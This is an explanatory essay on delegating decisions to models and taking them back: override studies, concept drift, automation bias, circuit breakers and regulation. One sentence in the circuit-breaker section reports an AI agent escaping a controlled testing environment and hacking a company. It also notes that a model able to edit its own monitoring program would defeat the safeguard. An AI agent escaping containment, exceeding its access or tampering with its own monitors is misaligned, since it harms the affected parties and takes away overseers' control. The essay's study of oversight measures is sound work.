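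Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms should replace human judgement in approving personal loans, because few borrowers default and the signs that one will are weak. But they also require that changing conditions be unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete. The hypothetical lender does not meet this requirement when its default rate doubles, although its loan officers would have no better feedback than the model.

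### The broken leg

Paul Meehl, the psychologist who started this line of research in 1954, also gave the best-known argument for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Someone who knows the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the prediction. The injury is decisive, but broken legs are too rare for their effect to show up in the data.

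People may also see that a prediction no longer answers the question that matters, as with accurate sepsis alerts for patients with COVID-19.

Meehl and his later colleagues warned that people who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. It gets 20 wrong because the data lack a relevant fact, and it gets 80% of the rest right. A reviewer catches 18 of those 20 errors but also overrides a tenth of the other 980 decisions for no good reason. These 98 overrides make about 78 right decisions wrong and about 20 wrong decisions right. Even counting the 18 errors caught, the reviewer's changes result in about 40 more wrong decisions than the model would have made alone.

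If conditions then change so that 200 of the 1,000 cases are exceptions, the same reviewer corrects 180 of them and loses a net 48 decisions among the other 800, for an overall gain of 132. A study from a stable period therefore isn't enough to decide whether an organisation should keep its reviewers. But the example assumes that the reviewer still notices 90% of the exceptions, which is doubtful if the new conditions are unfamiliar to everyone.

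### Overrides on average

An American car parts retailer used software to flag slow-selling products for removal from particular stores, but its buyers rejected more than half of the suggestions. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested whether the buyers were right. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some stores and ignored them in others that the researchers had chosen at random. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

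Bail judges also did worse than the software they overruled. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied a city where software recommended whether to release each defendant before trial (*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, 2023). Judges detained 12% of the low-risk defendants the software recommended releasing and released 54% of the high-risk defendants it recommended detaining (NBER, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, 2024).

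A judge might overrule the software only because they prefer to release more people, which is not a prediction error. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the software at that judge's own release rate, as in contraction, and estimated the missing outcomes by extending trends across judges. The share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher under the judges than under the software. About 90% of the judges did worse than the software, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges could have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

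The better judges had no more years of experience than the others. This fits Kahneman and Klein's second condition, that people need feedback to learn from experience, because selective labels leave judges without feedback on the people they detain. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and the ability to pay, none of which the software considered. The weaker judges overreacted to unrelated events. After hearing about a defendant who had been free before trial and now faced a charge for a serious violent crime, they released fewer of their other defendants, with no detectable improvement in their results. The city used this version of the software only until early 2020, when the pandemic stopped in-person interviews with defendants, so the study covers ordinary conditions.

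Company forecasters have a slightly better record. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 product sales forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust the software's figures. The adjustments improved average accuracy in three of the companies. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that they reduced average error in those three by 3.6 percentage points.

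Large adjustments tended to help, perhaps because people made them only when they had good information. Small adjustments often made the forecast worse. More than a third of upward adjustments at the three companies were in the wrong direction, which Fildes and Goodwin attribute to optimism. If the forecasters had been allowed to adjust forecasts only downward, average error would have fallen by over 20 points.

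The broken-leg argument requires people to know something that the software doesn't, and the evidence that they do is weak. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human adjustments typically improved the forecasts for just over half of the products. It found little evidence that forecasters made good use of information the software lacked, and they seemed to respond more to irrelevant or uninformative cues.

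Professional stock analysts came closer to matching a model. In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict share prices a year ahead from company reports, industry trends and economic data. It beat the analyst in 54.5% of predictions between 2001 and 2018, according to Maryland Smith (2024), the business school where Cao works. In the 2022 draft of the study, which covers 948,054 forecasts and has slightly different figures, removing the analysts' predictable biases closed about 69% of the gap between them and the model. Much of the model's advantage therefore came from avoiding errors that the analysts kept repeating.

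### Cases with little data

The retailer's buyers did much better with new products, where their overrides raised profitability by more than 23%, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). The average result was negative because the vast majority of the parts were older. A new part has no sales history for the software to use, and while a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets parts from a dealership instead of an independent retailer. But the buyers regularly talk to the manufacturers that supply the dealerships, and those manufacturers know which parts are selling.

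In the draft by Cao and colleagues, stock analysts were also more likely to beat the model where the records were thin or misleading, as with small companies, companies in financial distress and companies whose value lay mostly in intangible assets such as research. They also did relatively well when a company's competitors were changing quickly. That is the most direct evidence in these studies that people cope better with change, but it shows only that analysts' errors were often smaller than the model's, and both sets of forecasts could still have been poor.

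In both studies, some people had or could get information that the model lacked. The buyers could call a supplier, and an analyst might have followed a troubled company for years. These results give little reason to expect good judgement from people facing a new virus or an unprecedented market collapse, when nobody has the missing information yet.

The studies also predate today's language models, which can read a supplier's announcement or a news report about a failing company. People have therefore lost part of their advantage, though they keep it when the information comes from a private conversation or from something they saw that nobody recorded.

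### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, was better alone. The differences were 0.64 and 0.23 respectively in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages.

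The result depended on who was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One team of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

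Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence level made no significant difference on average. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone mainly in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as in most high-stakes decisions. They did better in tasks such as writing, although their average gain over the better of the two was not statistically significant.

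These findings are a problem for human oversight, because a reviewer adds most where people already outperform the model, and there are fewer such tasks as models improve. In forecasting, for instance, the best bots had nearly caught up with professionals by 2026. A sudden change could make the model worse than the reviewer again, but these experiments compare average performance on fixed tasks, so they can't show how soon the reviewer would notice.

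A later trial in medicine gave a similar result. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases and let a randomly chosen half of the doctors use GPT-4. Those doctors scored 6.5 percentage points higher than the others, but no better than GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and written cases leave out whatever a doctor would notice at the bedside.

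In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined, a person made the final decision. Cao and colleagues instead had the model make the final forecast, using the analysts' forecasts as extra data. In the 2022 draft, the combined model beat the original model in 55.8% of forecasts. It also avoided 32.2% of the original model's extreme errors and 76.3% of the analysts'. People can therefore contribute useful information even where their final decisions would make the results worse. This method is still vulnerable to drift, because the model learns from past data how much weight to give the analysts' forecasts, and the analysts may become more or less reliable when conditions change.

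### Google Flu Trends and the latest reading

Sometimes a very simple rule does better than both a large model and the experts who maintain it. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which estimated current flu levels from people's searches. Official US figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness took a week or two to appear. Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with past official figures and based the model on the 45 that predicted them best.

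Google's flu model underestimated the swine flu outbreak in the spring of 2009, which came outside the usual flu season. Engineers revised the model and added search terms, but it then began to overestimate flu cases. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) reported that the model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. News coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu, and changes to Google's search page probably encouraged such searches too. The relationship between searches and illness had changed, a problem known as concept drift. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

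Katsikopoulos and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested the flu rule that Gigerenzer cites, which uses no search data. It predicts that flu will account for the same share of doctor visits this week as in the most recent week on record. Over the years Google Flu Trends was running, the rule's average error was about half that of Google Flu Trends. The rule has no parameters to go out of date, so after a sudden change it is wrong only until the next official figure arrives.

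Yet Fildes and Goodwin criticise company forecasters for the same habit of trusting recent data. Some fitted their software only to the last six months of sales. Because of the window trade-off, this habit can fail for sales even though it works for flu.

- **Flu:** The official figures combine a very large number of visits, so chance affects them little. If they vary randomly by 0.05 percentage points and the true level drifts by 0.2 points a week, the formula for the best window gives less than one week, so the latest figure alone is best.
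- **Sales of one product:** If sales vary randomly by about 50 units a month and the underlying demand drifts by one unit, the best window is between eight and nine months. Someone who reacted to the latest month alone would mostly be following chance.

The simple rule therefore suits a quantity that changes quickly, contains little noise and has been measured recently. It would not help the hypothetical lender, whose latest complete outcomes are from loans it made a year ago. The rule also cannot predict that an epidemic is about to peak. Lazer and colleagues found that combining Google's estimates with recent official figures worked better than using either alone, so the search data were still useful when regularly corrected against those figures.

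### Why people may not be ready to take over

People who rarely need to correct a model can stop checking it properly. Suppose a reviewer sees 20 cases a day and the model is wrong in one of every 1,000. An error will come up about once every 50 working days. The reviewer could approve everything without looking and still be right 99.9% of the time. If a change in conditions makes errors ten times as common, there will still be only about one a week, among cases the reviewer has learned to trust. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, a tendency researchers call automation bias.

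A recommendation can also change a decision without changing what anyone believes. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation from an algorithm. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright's explanation is that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions. For example, a judge who releases someone against the algorithm's advice may expect more blame if that person commits a crime. Fear of blame could also stop a doctor from overriding a model that is out of date.

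People can also lose skills they no longer practise. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they performed without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could account for part of the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the fall appeared within months. Trainees who have always worked with AI may never acquire the skill.

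Even alert and skilled people can handle only a limited number of cases. The retailer that Fildes and Goodwin studied had four forecasters for more than 26,000 forecasts a week. Working 40 hours each on nothing else, they would have had about 22 seconds per forecast. In practice they adjusted only about 8% of them. If staff normally decide 2% of an organisation's cases and a model decides the rest, switching the model off multiplies the staff's workload by 50. The power cut overwhelmed the people who answered requests from Waymo's cars in a similar way.

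### How good advice could erode common knowledge

The people who take over from a model also rely on their profession's shared knowledge. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which accurate AI advice gradually destroys that knowledge. In this mathematical model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease responds to treatment, and knowledge of the particular case, and each makes the other more valuable. A person who studies a case learns about both and adds a little to the shared knowledge.

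When someone adds to general knowledge, most of the benefit goes to other people. A programmer who fixes a rare bug gains from the repair, but an explanation posted online mainly helps strangers, as MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) points out. When AI solves a particular problem, people have less reason to study it, so they also stop adding to general knowledge. That knowledge then goes out of date as the world changes, and eventually even good personal advice is useless because nobody understands enough to apply it.

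A simplified example, which does not use the paper's own equations, shows how this can produce a tipping point. Put general knowledge on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose a fifth of it goes out of date each year. If people keep learning, together they add 20 points a year, which is just enough to hold it at 100. Learning costs each person 30 and brings a benefit of:

benefit of learning = (1 − a) × general knowledge

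Without AI, people keep learning as long as general knowledge is above 30. That threshold rises to 60 if AI provides half of the case-specific information, and to 150 if it provides 80%. General knowledge is below 150, so at 80% everyone stops learning, and general knowledge falls to 51 after three years and 26 after six. Since 26 is below 30, withdrawing the AI then would not be enough to make people start learning again.

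Faster change makes the collapse more likely in this example. If 40% of general knowledge goes out of date each year, the same learning can sustain only 50 points. That is enough to keep people learning without AI, but if AI provides half the information, they stop learning once general knowledge falls below 60. The same AI did no harm when conditions changed more slowly.

Acemoglu and colleagues find that moderately accurate AI can make people better off, while very accurate AI can leave them worse off in the long run. In principle, the best policy is to ban AI advice temporarily so that general knowledge can recover, then permanently cap how accurate the advice may be. In the simplified example, suppose general knowledge has fallen to 50 while AI provides half the information. During a two-year ban, people would start learning again and raise general knowledge to 68. AI could then return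 at the same accuracy without stopping people from learning, but a version that provided 80% of the information would start the decline again.

Little direct evidence supports the model so far. MIT mentions falling activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, and calls this evidence suggestive. But people may have moved their questions elsewhere without learning less. The model predicts less damage where people must learn anyway, as in professions with compulsory training.

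AI can also add to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this and conclude that knowledge would still erode unless AI's contribution were very strong. That contribution may already be strong in mathematics. In medicine, someone still has to examine patients with a new disease and record what happens to them, although an AI system could then analyse the records faster than any doctor.

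The cap on accuracy is the hardest part of the proposal to defend. A hospital that followed it would give today's patients worse diagnoses than it could, to preserve knowledge for future patients. In the researchers' model, better ways of pooling what people learn also make a collapse less likely, and they always leave people better off. A hospital could start by having doctors record why they overrode a diagnostic model and what happened to the patient, and sharing those records with other hospitals.

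## Deciding what to delegate and how to take it back

People who make slightly worse decisions than a model in ordinary times may still be the better choice if they react sooner when conditions change. This depends on how often conditions change and how much harm results from correcting a decision late.

### A break-even rule

On average, delegating a decision to a model pays if:

gain per decision in ordinary times > change rate × extra response lag × loss per wrong decision

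The gain is how much better the model does than the fallback, meaning the person, rule or system that would otherwise decide. The change rate is the number of harmful changes per decision. The extra response lag is how many more decisions the model makes on outdated assumptions than the fallback would.

To illustrate the rule, suppose the hypothetical lender's model earns $20 more per loan than human underwriters would. Each loan is for $8,000, and a borrower who defaults repays nothing, so a jump in the default rate from 5% to 10% costs an extra $400 per loan until the lender reacts. Because outcomes take a year, the lender makes about 5,650 loans before its alarm sounds, and it stops using the model that day. The underwriters hear about layoffs from applicants, so they adjust after 1,000 loans, or ten weeks.

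The model therefore makes 4,650 more loans on the wrong terms than the underwriters would, which costs $1.86 million. Its advantage in ordinary times is only $104,000 a year, so one such change cancels about 18 years of gains. The lender should prefer the underwriters unless these changes are at least 18 years apart. American recessions began in 2001, 2007 and 2020, though defaults did not double in all of them.

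The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| What is different | Model's extra lag (loans) | Shortest gap between changes at which the model pays |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,650 | 18 years |
| The model earns $40 more per loan | 4,650 | 9 years |
| The underwriters need 3,000 loans to adjust | 2,650 | 10 years |
| The default rate jumps to 20% | 4,270 | 49 years |
| The lender keeps the old model while it spends four weeks retraining | 5,050 | 19 years |
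| Missed first payments double from 3% to 6% and reveal the change | 200 | 9 months |

Faster feedback makes by far the largest difference. If the lender counted late first payments as well as missed ones, and these rose from 5% to 10%, the alarm would sound after about 880 loans. That is sooner than the underwriters would react, so the model would be the better choice however often conditions changed. But a payment holiday could keep the alarm from detecting the change, and then the 18-year requirement would apply again.

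The underwriters' ten weeks is the least certain figure. If underwriters also waited for loans to default before changing their decisions, the model would have no extra lag and would always come out ahead. A lender could check its records to see how soon its underwriters changed their decisions in the last downturn. It could also let underwriters suspend the model but leave everyday decisions to the model. It would then keep most of the $20 and still react within ten weeks, as long as somebody kept talking to applicants.

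The rule compares averages, so following it can expose the lender to a loss it can't afford. The model loses a total of $2.26 million in one change. A lender with $1.5 million of capital could be insolvent by the time its alarm sounded, even if such changes came only once in 50 years. The rule is also a poor guide to decisions such as surgery, where gains to other patients don't make up for an irreversible mistake.

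### Passing unfamiliar cases to a person

An organisation can delegate some cases to a model and keep others. The model can abstain, passing a case to a reviewer when its prediction is too uncertain. Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow worked out for machines that read printed characters, is to abstain when the expected cost of an error is higher than the cost of a review. If a wrong answer costs $1,000 and a review costs $50, the model should abstain when its chance of being wrong is above 5%. If the reviewer is wrong in 3% of these cases, those errors add $30 to the average cost of a review, and the cut-off rises to 8%.

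Chow's rule works only if the model's estimate of its own uncertainty is about right. It can help with unfamiliar inputs but not with pure concept drift, because the lender's model would stay as confident as before.

Abstention can also fail if it happens too often. If a model suddenly refers ten times as many cases to people as usual, a queue forms, as it did for Waymo's cars. The organisation needs to decide beforehand which cases people will review first and what happens to the rest.

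### Limits on size and speed

A limit on the number or size of a model's decisions reduces the damage even if nobody notices the change. The limit should be based on how long the slowest feedback takes to arrive. Suppose the lender can afford to lose $1 million on the model's loans in a downturn, or $400 on each of 2,500 loans. If the model makes w loans a week, it will make 52w before the first changed outcomes arrive and another 446 before the alarm sounds. To stay within 2,500, it can make about 39 loans a week. Sending the other 61 to underwriters would cost about $63,000 a year in ordinary times.

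A cap on unsold houses would have reduced Zillow's losses in 2021, whether the forecast or the business caused them. It would also have slowed the company's growth, which is why companies are reluctant to set such caps.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, suggests similar limits for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (June 2026) includes human approval for transactions above a certain value. A bank would also need a limit on the total value of transactions, because an agent could lose just as much through many small ones.

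### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops a system automatically when a measurement passes a set limit. American stock exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, halt it again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The pause gives people time to find out whether there is a good reason for the fall.

The line can also give people a reason to panic. In January 2016, China introduced stock-market circuit breakers at 5% and 7%. As prices neared a breaker, investors who feared being unable to sell had a reason to sell immediately. The breakers closed the market early on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended them.

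A circuit breaker for a learned model can respond to signals that arrive quickly, such as the number of alerts or the share of recommendations that staff override. The FSB prefers organisations to set the thresholds before seeing results. This makes it harder for managers to explain away a bad month, but a threshold set in calm times may be too sensitive or not sensitive enough in a crisis.

A false alarm does little harm if the system can safely do nothing for a while. A stock market can close for 15 minutes, but a car can't safely stop in the middle of an intersection. For this reason, the FSB's description of a "kill switch" ranges from a complete shutdown to a gradual handover to people.

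The breaker also has to be outside the model's control, because a bank would have little protection if the model could edit the program that monitors it. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a controlled testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

### Granting and withdrawing authority in stages

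An organisation can give a model authority gradually. In shadow deployment, the model makes predictions on real cases, but nobody acts on those predictions. It might then advise staff, decide routine cases, and finally decide harder ones.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is considering staged evidence for medical devices that use generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper describes tests ranging from old patient records, through shadow deployment, to a prospective study (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Shadow deployment is safe because it doesn't affect patients, but it can't show what happens once doctors act on the predictions and change the outcomes.

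Delegating in stages also takes time. If the lender waited for a full year of outcomes at each of three stages, the model would need at least three years to gain full authority, and the economy might have changed by then.

Withdrawing authority from a model should require less evidence than granting it. Suppose a lender's underwriters have already adjusted to a possible downturn. Giving them the decisions saves $400 a loan if the default rate has doubled and costs $20 a loan if it hasn't. The lender should therefore switch to the underwriters once it thinks the chance that the rate has doubled is about 5%. It can switch only some of the decisions at first. The FSB suggests restricting a doubtful model to lower-risk uses until the concerns have passed.

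### Keeping something to compare the model with

A lender that uses a model for every decision can't tell how well people would have done. It could send a random 5% of applications to underwriters instead. If the underwriters' decisions earn the lender $20 less per loan than the model's, this costs an average of $1 across all loans, or $5,200 a year for a lender that makes 5,200 loans. It also gives the underwriters regular practice.

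About 260 loans a year would come from the underwriters, so their default rate would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The comparison could reveal a difference of five points but not a difference of one. Each year's results would also arrive a year late. A hospital could assign patients at random only where doctors considered both ways of deciding acceptable.

A second model can reveal errors before any outcome arrives, because the two models may disagree. Suppose each gets 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.25% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong in 3.1% of cases, so comparing them misses more than half of each model's errors. The FSB therefore finds comparisons most helpful when the other model uses different data or methods. But more varied models create more work, because someone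 has to settle each disagreement. The independent pair would disagree in 9.5% of cases and the correlated pair in 3.8%.

### A fallback that people have practised

The FSB also recommends that financial firms plan for the loss of an outside AI supplier, for instance by keeping the ability to run the service manually. This can be expensive. The lender's model is worth $104,000 a year, so keeping a spare underwriter at $80,000 a year would use up most of the gain.

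The lender could fall back on a simple rule, such as making only small loans to applicants with the strongest records until it understands the new conditions. This would turn away many good borrowers, but the lender could apply it immediately with few staff. An older version of the model would be a worse fallback because it would share the assumption that 5% of borrowers default.

A company could test whether its plan for taking decisions back from a model is realistic by switching the model off on an ordinary day, with extra staff on call, and measuring how quickly the queue grows. The test would cause some delays, but the company would learn about them before a crisis.

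### What the rules allow a model to change

Regulators usually assess a product as it is on the day they examine it. A model may become dangerous if it can't change after that, but once it changes, it is no longer quite the product they assessed. The main regulators have dealt with this problem in different ways.

The FDA lets manufacturers get approval for some changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the FDA's final guidance from August of that year, recommends that the plan describe the changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assess their effects. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but any change outside the plan still needs one. The law firm Ballard Spahr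 (2025) notes that a plan can cover both automatic and manual updates, whether for one hospital or for all of them.

Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease, has been through an update of this kind. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity on patients whose records the developers had not used for training. It also had to do no worse than the old version in patient subgroups.

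These plans describe changes to the software rather than changes in the world, so a plan that allows retraining on recent patients could help with a disease nobody foresaw, provided the device's intended use stayed the same. But the manufacturer would need enough outcomes from the new conditions to run the tests, and targets set before the change might no longer be right. Few devices had plans before the final guidance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 had one.

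The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit applications. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't require a new assessment. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetime.

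Article 15 addresses part of the feedback problem in predictive policing and hospital models. It may not cover a model whose predictions change how doctors treat patients if the model doesn't keep learning. Monitoring under Article 72 could detect the effect, but only if the provider tracks patient outcomes as well as accuracy.

These requirements will not apply to many older systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a high-risk system already in use before the rules apply generally falls under them only if its design later changes significantly. A private lender could therefore keep an old credit model outside the rules by leaving its design alone, however much the economy changed. Routine retraining may not count as a significant change, but a lender that is unsure has a reason to put off updates.

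American bank regulators rely more on advice than on approval. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other regulators on April 17, replaced guidance from 2011. It advises banks to check whether models still work as products, clients and markets change, and to consider the combined risk from models that share data, assumptions or methods, which is the monoculture problem inside a single bank.

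Under the guidance, a bank with an urgent need can use a new model before finishing validation if it takes precautions, such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. In a sudden downturn, the lender could try a recession model on a few loans while testing continued.

But the guidance is a weak safeguard. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe or illegal practices. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that one of the other two regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

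The FSB's 12 practices do cover AI agents, but they are voluntary too. The FSB published the final version on October 15, 2026, four months after the consultation. In it, the FSB advises firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and warned that agents may interpret goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another warning, that an agent's abilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A bank could therefore need to review an agent's authority even if nobody had retrained its model.

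### Whether approval is slower than change

Writing the rules has taken much longer than the changes they are meant to address. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Lawmakers had to add a chapter on general-purpose models along the way. By comparison, the share of patients with sepsis alerts more than doubled within six weeks in 2020.

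In July 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. They now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026, to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. According to Legal 500, the official reason was that the technical standards and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were both behind schedule. Without standards, companies would have had to guess how to comply. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) adds that a company that follows the published standards will be legally presumed to comply.

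That is a reasonable argument for waiting, but the delay leaves people unprotected if their lender uses an outdated model in the meantime. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) also criticises the delay, but argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time. The new dates are fixed, so they will apply even if the standards are late again.

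A law that requires monitoring and tested procedures can stay the same while the models change, so rules that change slowly don't necessarily delay each update. A change control plan also removes most of the wait for the updates it covers. The wait matters most for updates outside the plan, and it matters more as feedback gets faster. Suppose the lender needed six months' approval for each correction and had to keep using the old model until then, which would add 2,600 loans to its lag. If it learned from year-long outcomes, the lag would grow by less than half, from 5,650 loans to 8,250. If it learned from missed first payments, the lag would more than triple, from 1,200 to 3,800, and the model would be worth using only if changes in conditions were at least 11 years apart instead of nine months.

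Most of that loss is avoidable if the lender can restrict or suspend the model without waiting for permission to replace it. A strict approval process for new models can still let organisations restrict or suspend old ones immediately.

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approving generative AI devices and rely more on monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). In the FDA (2026) announcement, Michelle Tarver, head of its device centre, said patients and clinicians deserve an approach that keeps pace with innovation. The proposal could get better devices to patients sooner, and it suits uses where doctors quickly learn whether the device was right. Where outcomes take years or never become known, monitoring can't replace the evidence that the FDA would no longer require before approval.
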